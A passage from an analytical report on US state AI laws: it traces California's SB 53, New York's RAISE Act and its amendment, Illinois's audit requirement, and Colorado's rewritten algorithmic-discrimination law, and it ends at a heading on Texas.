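The study's effect is harder to judge. Wiener had promised on the day of the veto to work with the group, and he filed SB 53 before the group reported, so he would probably have tried again without the study. But the report gave him a text that Newsom had commissioned and publicly praised. Newsom could still have vetoed a bill based on his own experts' advice, but he would have had to explain why, and he could no longer have objected that nobody had studied the evidence.

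The case also offers only limited evidence of what legislators do with studies. Newsom requested this one after vetoing the bill, and he had the power to veto the next one. When a legislative committee replaces a bill's duties with a study, nobody with that much power has necessarily committed to acting on the results.

### Would industry have accepted a transparency law anyway?

A rival explanation is that a law requiring leading developers to publish safety frameworks would have passed without the study, because they already published them. In 2024, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made voluntary commitments to test their models and set up safety protocols. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already treated published frameworks as good practice, and Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments. Its sponsors told legislators that the requirements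 were minimal compared with what companies were already doing.

Disclosure also appeals to people who distrust detailed regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

But the overlap with existing practice didn't make companies accept SB 1047. The Assembly's staff had made nearly the same argument for that bill in June 2024, and industry groups opposed it anyway. They may have objected more to the release ban, the audits or the threat of large damages than to the safety protocols.

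SB 53 also faced industry opposition. On September 9, 2025, four days after the final amendments, eight groups were still on record against it, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Trade associations speak for many companies, and individual developers took different positions, but this opposition doesn't suggest that the industry was ready to accept any transparency bill. After the 2024 veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, a list that didn't include frontier safety.

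The requirement to publish safety frameworks fits both explanations, because the working group recommended more transparency about safety practices and companies had already begun to describe theirs voluntarily. Outside evaluation is a better test, because the report recommended it but developers had often given evaluators little time and limited access. If the report had determined the law's content, some duty to allow independent checks should have survived. None did, so the report probably affected when California acted, and Newsom's willingness to sign, more than how much the law required of companies.

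## New York cut its law after passage and Illinois added audits

New York and Illinois each enacted a frontier safety law within ten months of California's SB 53, and both laws take most of their text from it. New York's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed only on the promise that it would be replaced. Illinois legislators took up the California text in May 2026 and added a requirement for a yearly outside audit, which legislators in California and New York had proposed and then dropped.

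### The RAISE Act up to the vote

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025 as S 6953 and A 6453. The bill-tracking site Open States dates the first amended version, print A, to June 3 and the second, print B, to June 9. Both chambers passed the bill on June 12.

The New York State Senate's copy of the March print put its main duties on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before releasing such a model, a company had to write a safety protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The print also covered models made by *distillation*, or training a smaller model on a larger one's output.

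Penalties could reach 5% of everything the company had spent on computing for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. The June 3 print replaced these percentages with caps of $10 million and $30 million, which lowered the maximum penalties for companies that had spent more than $200 million and raised them for those that had spent less. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

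The table compares both prints of the bill with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amendment that replaced the law in 2026.

| Subject | March 2025 print | June 3, 2025 print | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
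| Distilled models | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Harm that counts | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Release at an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Yearly | None |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Attorney general, within 72 hours | Homeland security division, within 72 hours | New oversight office, within 72 hours |
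| Maximum penalty | 5%, then 15%, of training compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | Same | January 1, 2027 |

Accounts of the law differ on when New York dropped the audit requirement, and therefore on who dropped it. The June 3 print in the New York State Senate's records still contains it. On June 12, after the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes (2025) listed its provisions in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. He included published protocols, risk evaluations, incident reports and penalties, but neither audits nor whistleblower protection. A sponsor would have little reason to leave out two popular features, so legislators most likely removed both in the June 9 print, before the vote. A press release can omit provisions, but this one is hard to reconcile with the view that Hochul removed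 the audit requirement.

The release ban lasted longer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists it among the duties in the version that passed, but the June 9 print had already weakened it. Under the June 3 text, a developer was responsible for harm that another person inflicted if the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely. The final print in the New York State Senate's records made the developer responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

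### Why the governor gained power after the vote

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June but did not deliver it to Hochul until December 9. A New York governor has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to act on a delivered bill, or 30 if the legislature is out of session. The blogger thezvi pointed out that summer in *RTFB* that delivery could take six months.

Before the vote, a governor who dislikes a bill can only threaten a veto and hope that legislators change the text. Once the bill passes, legislators can no longer amend it. Sponsors who reject the governor's terms then face a veto, which would force them to start again in January unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override it. They therefore have a reason to accept any version they prefer to no law. The governor's leverage is also limited, because a veto would have put her on record against AI safety rules. This may be why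 the final deal contained some provisions that California's law did not.

The wait also let Hochul offer the text of California's SB 53. That bill did not yet contain its transparency duties when the New York legislature voted in June, but Governor Newsom had signed it by December. Hochul could then ask for a law that another large state had already adopted, instead of defending a list of deletions. Companies could hardly call it unworkable, since they would have to comply with it in California anyway.

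Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. Legislators introduced the agreed replacement in January as A 9449 and S 8828, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. S 8828 repeals the act's entire statutory article and inserts a new one under the same name.

The original version was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or March 19, 2026, counting from Hochul's signature. She signed the amendment on March 27, so New York seems to have banned the release of unreasonably risky models for about eight days.

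### What New York lost and gained

Changing the size test from spending to revenue favors young companies. The original law would have applied every duty to a startup that had spent $200 million on training but sold almost nothing. Under the amendment, that startup must publish a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The change disadvantages a developer that has large revenues from other products and has trained one frontier model cheaply. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models have no duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

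Removing the release ban took away the law's only standard for acceptable risk. A large developer must now describe in its framework how it considers risk when deciding whether to release a model, and must follow what it wrote. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework, but not because a model that complies with the framework is too dangerous. The June 3 print also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, while the amendment provides only for money penalties.

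New York adopted California's definition of an incident but kept its own reporting deadline, which gives developers 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Under earlier versions of the New York bill, the theft of a model's weights could count as an incident before anyone was hurt. Theft alone no longer counts, so the shorter deadline applies to fewer events.

The main gain is the new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Starting in January 2028, the office will publish a yearly report on incidents. Large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. They also share the office's operating costs, which avoids the usual objection from fiscal committees about cost to the state.

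Unlike California's Department of Technology, the office can write regulations, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. New York could tighten its law without another vote, at least on disclosure, though the office could hardly use its power over reporting to restore the release ban. The office's direct penalties are small. A company that fails to register owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

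Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the delay until January 2027 gives developers more time to prepare. By then, they will have had a year of experience under California's law.

### Illinois takes up the text

SB 315 was a placeholder for its first sixteen months. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* records that it originally made only technical changes to a predatory lending law. On May 11, 2026, Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen filed *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, which replaced the entire text with a frontier safety bill.

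The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it unanimously six days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois legislators modeled their bill on the California and New York laws, hoping to advance a national standard, according to Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine says all three laws use "the same core regulatory template." The later states made some changes to the text.

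| Passage | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophic risk | "more than 50 people" | "more than fifty people" | "more than 50 people" |
| What a framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Purposes for which sharing a model isn't deployment | "developing or evaluating" | "developing or evaluating" | "researching, developing, or evaluating" |
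| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost entirely. In Counsel Stack's text of the California law, the definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", and the other two laws use the same words. All three also list the same crimes that a model might commit without supervision, ending with "theft by false pretense". New York's penal code generally calls this offense larceny, so the state's drafters evidently kept California's wording.

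Small differences in wording can change how these laws apply. The phrase "in detail" in New York's law gives the attorney general a basis for challenging a vague framework, which the California and Illinois wording does not clearly provide. Illinois added the word "researching", which lets a developer share an unreleased model with outside researchers without triggering the duties that come with a release.

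Illinois also borrowed from New York's amendment, taking the 72-hour deadline, the higher penalty for repeat violations, and the registration statement with its fees. Companies must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Illinois seems to have copied a mistake in the registration section too, since two sets of drafters are unlikely to have made it independently. Both laws penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without registering, but they define only a frontier model and a large frontier developer. Courts can probably guess what legislators meant.

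Illinois followed California on whistleblowers because New York's law no longer had a section on them. A draft bill in Congress now closely tracks the three states' framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### How the Illinois audit works

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York law. But a New York draft, the June 3 print of the RAISE Act, required a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", and Illinois uses the same words. Both texts also give a newly covered company 90 days and have the auditor examine the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

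Illinois legislators therefore seem to have combined California's enacted law with the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Someone outside both legislatures could instead have supplied the wording to each. Looking only at enacted laws to study how policies spread would hide this connection and make the audit look like Illinois's own invention.

The Illinois General Assembly's final text sets out the process:

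1. **Hiring.** The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by having employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety, but no state agency approves it.
2. **Access.** The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.
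3. **Checking.** The auditor decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls.
4. **Reporting.** The report explains any material departures from the requirements, recommends improvements, and describes the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.
5. **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

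A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A company isn't penalized for receiving a critical audit, but the attorney general could use it as evidence that the company broke its own framework, which does carry a penalty.

The audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose a company's framework promises to test, before every release, whether the model can help users with biological weapons. An auditor could discover that the company skipped the test for one model. But if the framework promised only a weak test and the company ran it, the auditor would have no legal standard for failing the company. The auditor could recommend a better test, but the company could ignore the advice.

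Some of the checks go beyond the framework. The audited section also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor can compare a company's public claims with its internal results. This may be the most useful part of the audit, because neither the public nor the state can make that comparison now. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections of the law, so the auditor isn't required to check whether the company reported its incidents.

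Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition as saying that SB 315 "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure." The state has to rely on the auditor to verify the disclosures, because companies may redact trade secrets and security details from the report and officials can get only a redacted version, even on request. New York's original bill would have given the attorney general the full report on request.

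The framework and audit duties both begin on January 1, 2028, so the first audit of a full year's compliance probably won't appear before 2029. A company can instead follow a federal standard designated by the state, but only if that standard requires comparable outside audits.

### The bar on local rules

SB 315 makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State". Under the Illinois constitution, Chicago and many other municipalities have *home rule*, a broad power to govern their own affairs unless the state limits it. The new law removes that power for frontier models, so Chicago couldn't require its own audits or ban the release of a model.

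Illinois's bar on local rules is broader than California's, which blocks only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. An Illinois city that wanted to regulate a chatbot for another reason, such as its effect on children, might have to argue that it was regulating a product and not the frontier model inside it. Local rules on simpler software, such as a program that screens tenants, should be unaffected. New York's amendment has no similar bar.

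Companies find it easier to deal with one state regulator than with one in every large city, so the bar on local regulation may have made the rest of the bill more acceptable to them. The state gave up little, since a city would struggle to supervise a frontier developer anyway.

### Why the audit passed in Illinois

Company support is the most visible difference between Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 1047, which also required audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. But they had also expressed support for New York's law, which had no audit requirement by the time Hochul signed it. Their position in Illinois shows that they could accept an audit requirement, but not whether they asked for mild terms in exchange for their support or gave it because the terms were already mild.

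Bipartisan sponsorship explains less of the Illinois outcome than the final list of sponsors suggests. LegiScan lists 11 Republican sponsors, including the party's leaders in both chambers, but only one of them, Senator Sue Rezin, had joined before the Senate voted. The rest signed on once the bill was clearly going to pass, and Democrats had enough votes without them. New York's bill also had a Republican co-sponsor, according to BillTrack50, and the California Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 almost unanimously. Despite this wide support, the audit requirement did not survive in either state.

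The support of legislative leaders probably mattered more. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch was briefly the bill's chief sponsor in the House, and his *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law* credits a working group of House Democrats with the preparatory work. The final vote came only 16 days after the new text was filed. During that time, the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its rules, the only recorded vote there that split members. Opponents had little time to organize, whereas in New York they had six months to lobby the governor after the legislature had finished.

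Adding an audit cost large developers less by May 2026 than it would have in 2024. California's law was already in force and New York's was due to take effect the following January, so these companies had to write and follow safety frameworks whatever Illinois did. Illinois's audit added the expense of having someone check them. In 2024, the same companies would have had to set up the whole system. A late starting date can't fully explain why Illinois was able to add audits, because SB 1047 also delayed them. Its audits would have begun in 2026, more than a year after the bill reached Newsom, and Illinois's begin about 18 months after Pritzker signed.

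The existing template also changed what the audit covered. Legislators copied the audit requirement almost word for word from the June 3 version of New York's bill into the Illinois law. Both texts require an audit of compliance with "this section". New York's section contained the release ban and the duty to have appropriate safeguards, so an auditor would have had to judge whether a model's risks were unreasonable. The Illinois section consists mainly of duties to publish information and follow company-written rules, so the same wording requires much less. That difference is probably the best explanation of why the audit passed, and it also makes the companies' support less surprising.

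On May 15, 2026, four days after the Illinois text appeared, Gounardes introduced S 10373 to add yearly outside checks to the amended RAISE Act. Under the bill (New York State Senate, 2026), verifiers would assess whether a company had followed its own framework, whether its redactions were justified and whether its public statements matched the verifiers' findings. The bill is stronger than Illinois's law because officials could inspect the unredacted report and, from 2029, companies could hire only verifiers that the new state office had accredited.

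FastDemocracy's *S 10373* lists no action after the bill went to committee on the day Gounardes filed it. Like SB 315, the bill had the advantages of an existing template and a narrow audit, but it lacked the visible backing from legislative leaders that helped SB 315. It was also filed late in New York's session, so its lack of progress is weak evidence that legislators or companies objected to the audit itself.

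## Colorado's AI law and similar bills in Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Colorado's Senate Bill (SB) 24-205 of 2024 was the country's first broad law on AI in high-risk decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before the state had enforced any of it. Connecticut, Virginia and Texas considered similar bills, but none passed its version intact.

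### How Colorado passed SB 24-205

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, worked with Connecticut's James Maroney on identical bills that other states or Congress could copy, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. As the Colorado bill neared its final votes, Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont said he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez then had to drop his bill or go ahead alone. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration was among those urging him to turn the bill into a task force. He refused, and the bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7.

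By then, the bill had lost the part that mattered most for frontier models, its duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties were in the introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) but not in the enacted text. Apart from a rule that AI systems must identify themselves to the people they interact with, the enacted duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make an important decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one.

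Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed the bill on May 17, 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had asked him to veto it, arguing that legislators had rushed it. Polis wrote in his signing letter that he was approving the bill "with reservations". He objected to its "complex compliance regime" and to the prospect of a different law in every state. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* reported that he also objected to the bill regulating the results of using AI "regardless of intent".

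That last objection was about a central part of the law, but American employment law already lets workers challenge some practices that have discriminatory effects without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. SB 24-205 also defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact, so it mostly required companies to look for discrimination that other laws already prohibited.

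The law's main duties were due to begin on February 1, 2026. Polis asked companies and others to use the time before then to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* reports that almost immediately afterward, Polis signed a letter promising to revisit the law, along with its sponsor, Rodriguez, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who was responsible for enforcing it. They made this promise more than a year before the law applied to anyone.

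### A task force, a failed rewrite and a second group

Rodriguez had refused to replace his bill with a study, but Colorado also commissioned one through a separate act. The act turned a task force on facial recognition into the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Its members had to include an expert in generative AI and an advocate for people who had experienced discrimination by AI, according to The Colorado Sun (2024).

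The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists 26 members, including trade association leaders, a union official and consumer advocates. They met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. The report found general agreement on only a "handful of relatively minor" changes, which it didn't describe. The task force thought further talks could produce agreement on other subjects, including which decisions the law should cover and when companies should assess their systems. It made no substantive recommendation on the most important disputes.

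The table lists the main disputes it left open and how the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) resolved them a year later.

| Dispute in February 2025 | Result in SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| How much an AI system must influence a decision before the law applies | Its output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome |
| Whether to keep the duty of care | Removed |
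| Exemption for organizations with fewer than 50 employees | Removed, along with the duties it covered |
| Whether companies should get a chance to fix violations | Usually 60 days, under a provision that expires in 2030 |
| Trade secrets | A company that withholds information must say so, but no longer has to give a basis |
| The right to appeal | Human review where "commercially reasonable" |

Industry got what it wanted on most of these points, but not through the task force. Businesses and consumer advocates failed to reach a deal in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August. With the law's starting date six months away, legislators passed only a postponement, SB25B-004, which moved the date to June 30, 2026 (update to Werner, 2024, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*).

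Polis then formed a working group of technology, business, labor and legal leaders, which produced the framework for SB 26-189. Legislators passed the bill in less than two weeks with few changes, by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The final vote came at 1:30 a.m. on May 12, 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor*. Polis signed the bill two days later.

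Both groups included opposing interests, so membership alone doesn't explain why the second succeeded. The second group had a nearer deadline and was working at the request of a governor who could sign the result. Also, a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law in April, in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. By the time legislators voted, supporters of that law could no longer be sure its duties would take effect if they refused a compromise.

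### What changed, duty by duty

SB 24-205 tried to make companies prevent discrimination before a decision, while SB 26-189 mainly gives people information and a chance to object afterward. Both laws distinguish developers, which make the software, from deployers, the organizations that use it.

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Developers and deployers must protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | No such duty, but existing discrimination laws still apply |
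| Risk program | Deployers must run one and review it regularly | None |
| Impact assessment | On deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Information from developer to deployer | Uses, limits, training data and testing for discrimination | Uses, limits, training data and instructions for human review |
| Notice before a decision | Normally given directly to the person, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
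| After an adverse decision | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role, with more detail on request |
| Correction | An opportunity to correct wrong personal data | Instructions for correcting it, on request |
| Human review | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Review on request, if commercially reasonable |
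| Discovery of discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |

The new law requires companies to notify consumers, offer an appeal, and explain the system's role after an adverse decision. It also gives people a way to learn which software and what kinds of personal data the company used. Some news accounts understated these requirements. KUNC reported that companies would only have to notify consumers and offer an appeal.

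The biggest cut to the explanation requirements is the duty to give the "principal reason or reasons" for a decision. A landlord could tell a rejected tenant that a screening program's score influenced the result without saying why her score was low. The attorney general's rules could require more useful explanations, since SB 26-189 directs him to clarify what these disclosures should contain.

SB 26-189 defines human review better than SB 24-205, which didn't describe what a reviewer had to do. The reviewer now needs training, the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and may not simply defer to the software. But SB 26-189 requires review only where it is "commercially reasonable", which gives companies more room to refuse than the earlier "technically feasible" standard,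 because human review is nearly always technically feasible if a company is willing to pay for the reviewer's time.

The new law covers less than the old one in some areas and more in others. Legal services are no longer on the list of covered decisions. Health providers and their contractors are broadly exempt except when they make employment decisions, but they must still give patients some general information. Small companies, however, have the same duties as large ones. The old law also treated a bank as compliant if regulators already examined its use of AI under equally strict rules. The new law drops this exemption but lets lenders combine their state and federal notices.

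### One rejected loan applicant under both laws

Suppose a Colorado resident applies online for a $15,000 loan from a nonbank finance company that has 200 employees and uses scoring software from an outside developer. She earns $82,000 a year, but the software lists her income as $28,000. It gives her a low score, and the company rejects her application.

Before anyone applied, SB 24-205 would have required a company that used AI to screen applicants to assess whether the software might discriminate, and to run a program to manage that risk. Before making a decision, the company would have had to tell the applicant that an AI system would play a substantial part in it. If the company rejected her, it would have had to give its main reasons, such as insufficient income, and identify the type and source of the data. She could then have corrected any wrong data and appealed to a person.

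Under SB 26-189, a link near the application form can serve as the first notice. Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. It must also tell her how to request more information and exercise her rights. If she asks, the company must tell her what kinds of personal data it used and where they came from, to the extent the developer has supplied that information. She can then follow the instructions for correcting the income figure and ask for a trained reviewer to look at her pay records.

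She could get the loan under either law, but the new one expects her to take more of the steps herself. Dropping the requirement to give reasons probably wouldn't hurt her much, because federal law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Rejected job applicants often have no equivalent federal right, so the change could matter more in hiring.

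The company might instead have her income right but use software that scores people of her ethnic background lower than others who are equally likely to repay. She would then have no false data to correct, and the law doesn't let her "correct" a score or prediction. A human reviewer might approve her loan without noticing that the software had treated hundreds of other people the same way.

SB 24-205 would have required the company to check for that pattern at least once a year and to notify the attorney general within 90 days if it found discrimination. SB 26-189 doesn't require anyone to check. The applicant could sue under existing discrimination law, but she would struggle to prove a pattern because she knows only about her own rejection.

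The new law would give her some help in a discrimination case. The company must keep relevant records for three years, and a court can divide fault between the company and the software's developer. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for discrimination the other caused, which SB 24-205 did not do. Neither law lets her sue over a missing notice or a refused review, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties.

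### Did the rewrite fix the law or remove its protection?

The first argument for the rewrite is that the old duties covered so many organizations. An employer with 60 workers that bought software to rank résumés would have needed a risk management program and a yearly assessment. Completing all the paperwork would have given it only a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning that the attorney general could still try to prove it had been careless. The law also covered software that was "capable of altering" a decision, which made it hard to tell which software was covered.

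Industry critics objected to the law, and the 2025 task force, which included consumer advocates, also reported that some concerns about its definitions, exemptions and assessment schedule seemed valid. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the resulting bill, SB 26-189, as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its effects on people. An alliance of labor and consumer groups called the bill "a good first step" and welcomed its path to holding developers responsible for discrimination.

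Critics of the rewrite argue that individuals can't replace the checks it removed. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from a privacy advocacy group, lists what was lost, including the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It also notes that many organizations likely to use these systems are exempt. State Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, told colleagues that the bill did "nowhere near enough" but voted for it because he preferred some regulation to none.

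Enforcement may be weak even where duties remain. The act gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimate that the work would need four-tenths of one employee. That money must cover rules and enforcement for employers, landlords, lenders and schools. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

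The rewrite did both, but legislators could have narrowed the definition of a covered system, or required assessments less often, and still kept a duty to test for discrimination. The task force had listed the timing of assessments among the problems that more discussion could solve, but the rewrite removed assessments altogether.

It's hard to say how much protection Colorado residents lost in practice. No company ever had to show the state an assessment under SB 24-205, so there is no record of whether the assessments would have found discrimination or just produced paperwork. Labor and consumer groups may have supported the new law because they valued the rights it created, or because they feared the old law would never take effect.

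### How delay gives opponents more chances

Colorado's law kept moving further into the future.

| Date | Event | When the duties would begin |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs SB 24-205 | February 1, 2026 |
| August 2025 | Special session passes a postponement | June 30, 2026 |
| May 2026 | Legislature passes the replacement | January 1, 2027 |
| October 2026 | U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for at least 12 more months after the final rules | Around the end of 2027, if the state agreed |

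Each wait gave opponents another chance to change the law. The original schedule allowed a full legislative session and a special session before any duties applied, and the August postponement added the 2026 session. Supporters had to defend the law each time because opponents needed to win only once.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if opponents have a 40% chance of weakening a law in any one session, a law that faces one session before taking effect has a 60% chance of starting intact. A law that faces three has about a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The real chances aren't equal or independent, but more sessions still mean more risk.

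Laws are also easier to weaken before they take effect. In early 2026, no Coloradan had used SB 24-205 to correct a mistake or overturn a rejection, so no one could tell legislators what they would personally lose if it were weakened. Companies, meanwhile, could already estimate their costs. Companies that expect a law to change also have good reason to put off preparing for it, and can then truthfully say they need more time.

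A postponement is often the easiest thing to pass when the two sides can't agree. In August 2025, Colorado legislators only had to agree that February was too soon, without settling whether to keep the duty of care. The delay looked neutral, but it meant the federal lawsuit could begin and the governor's new group could finish its work before the law took effect.

Governor Polis had asked for changes when he signed Colorado's bill, and its sponsor had agreed to revisit it, so legislators would probably have tried to amend it even if it had taken effect sooner. California legislators had less opportunity to amend SB 53 before it took effect, about three months after Governor Newsom signed it, because their next session hadn't begun. Illinois's outside audits start after a longer delay, but leading AI companies supported that law and have less reason to attack it.

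There are also good reasons to wait. SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day companies' duties begin, so companies might see the final rules only shortly before they must follow them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) called for either a later date or a binding grace period. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise didn't bind future enforcement.

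Other business groups also criticized the short schedule at the October hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. On the consumer side, EPIC and two other organizations argued in joint comments that the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility. Rulemaking can therefore also weaken or strengthen the law without a vote in the legislature. The January date still stood on November 20, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described what companies would have to do.

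Most of the replacement, SB 26-189, including its repeal of the old duties, takes effect only on January 1, 2027, and nothing in its text postpones those duties past June 30, 2026. Read literally, SB 24-205 therefore took effect that day and will last six months. This hasn't mattered in practice because the court order of April 27 blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Weiser also confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the old law over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

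### Connecticut: the governor didn't need a veto

Connecticut's Senate passed Maroney's first SB 2 by 24 to 12 in April 2024. Lamont threatened to veto it, and the House never voted on it. Maroney tried again in 2025, and the Senate passed a much weaker SB 2 by 32 to 4. Lamont still resisted the bill, and it died in the House too.

Removing duties won votes in both states. Opposition fell from 12 votes to 4 in Connecticut's Senate and from 7 to 1 in Colorado's. But wider Senate support was not enough for Maroney while Governor Lamont remained opposed, because House leaders had little reason to spend the last days of a short session on a bill he might reject. Lamont therefore stopped both Connecticut bills without vetoing either, so a count of vetoes would miss his influence.

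In 2026, Connecticut enacted an omnibus AI law, which *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) calls the CART Act. Some duties began on October 1, including a requirement that larger employers disclose in their federal WARN Act notices of mass layoffs whether the layoffs involved AI. This could help the state measure AI's effect on jobs, but neither the disclosure rule nor the state's voluntary pilot for independent verification organizations requires bias testing of hiring software.

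### Virginia: a narrower bill and a veto

Virginia's HB 2094 of 2025 borrowed Colorado's basic design, requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care. It was narrower than SB 24-205 in some respects. For example, its definition of high-risk systems focused on those a developer specifically intended to make important decisions autonomously or be a substantial factor in them. This would have left out some general software that a customer later used for such decisions.

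Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill in March 2025 despite its narrower scope. He argued that it would discourage investment and job creation, and that existing laws on discrimination and privacy already protected people. The Senate had passed the bill by only 21 votes to 19, far from the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

Polis had made a similar argument about innovation but signed his state's bill. Colorado's broad law then became the starting point for negotiations, in which consumer groups could give up its strongest duties in exchange for clearer individual rights. Virginia's supporters had no law to bargain with, and when the legislature took up AI oversight again in 2026, the result was the study of verification organizations. Signing the bill therefore left Colorado residents with more protection than the veto left Virginians, although differences in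 party control and sponsors may explain part of the contrast.

### Texas: from reasonable care to intent

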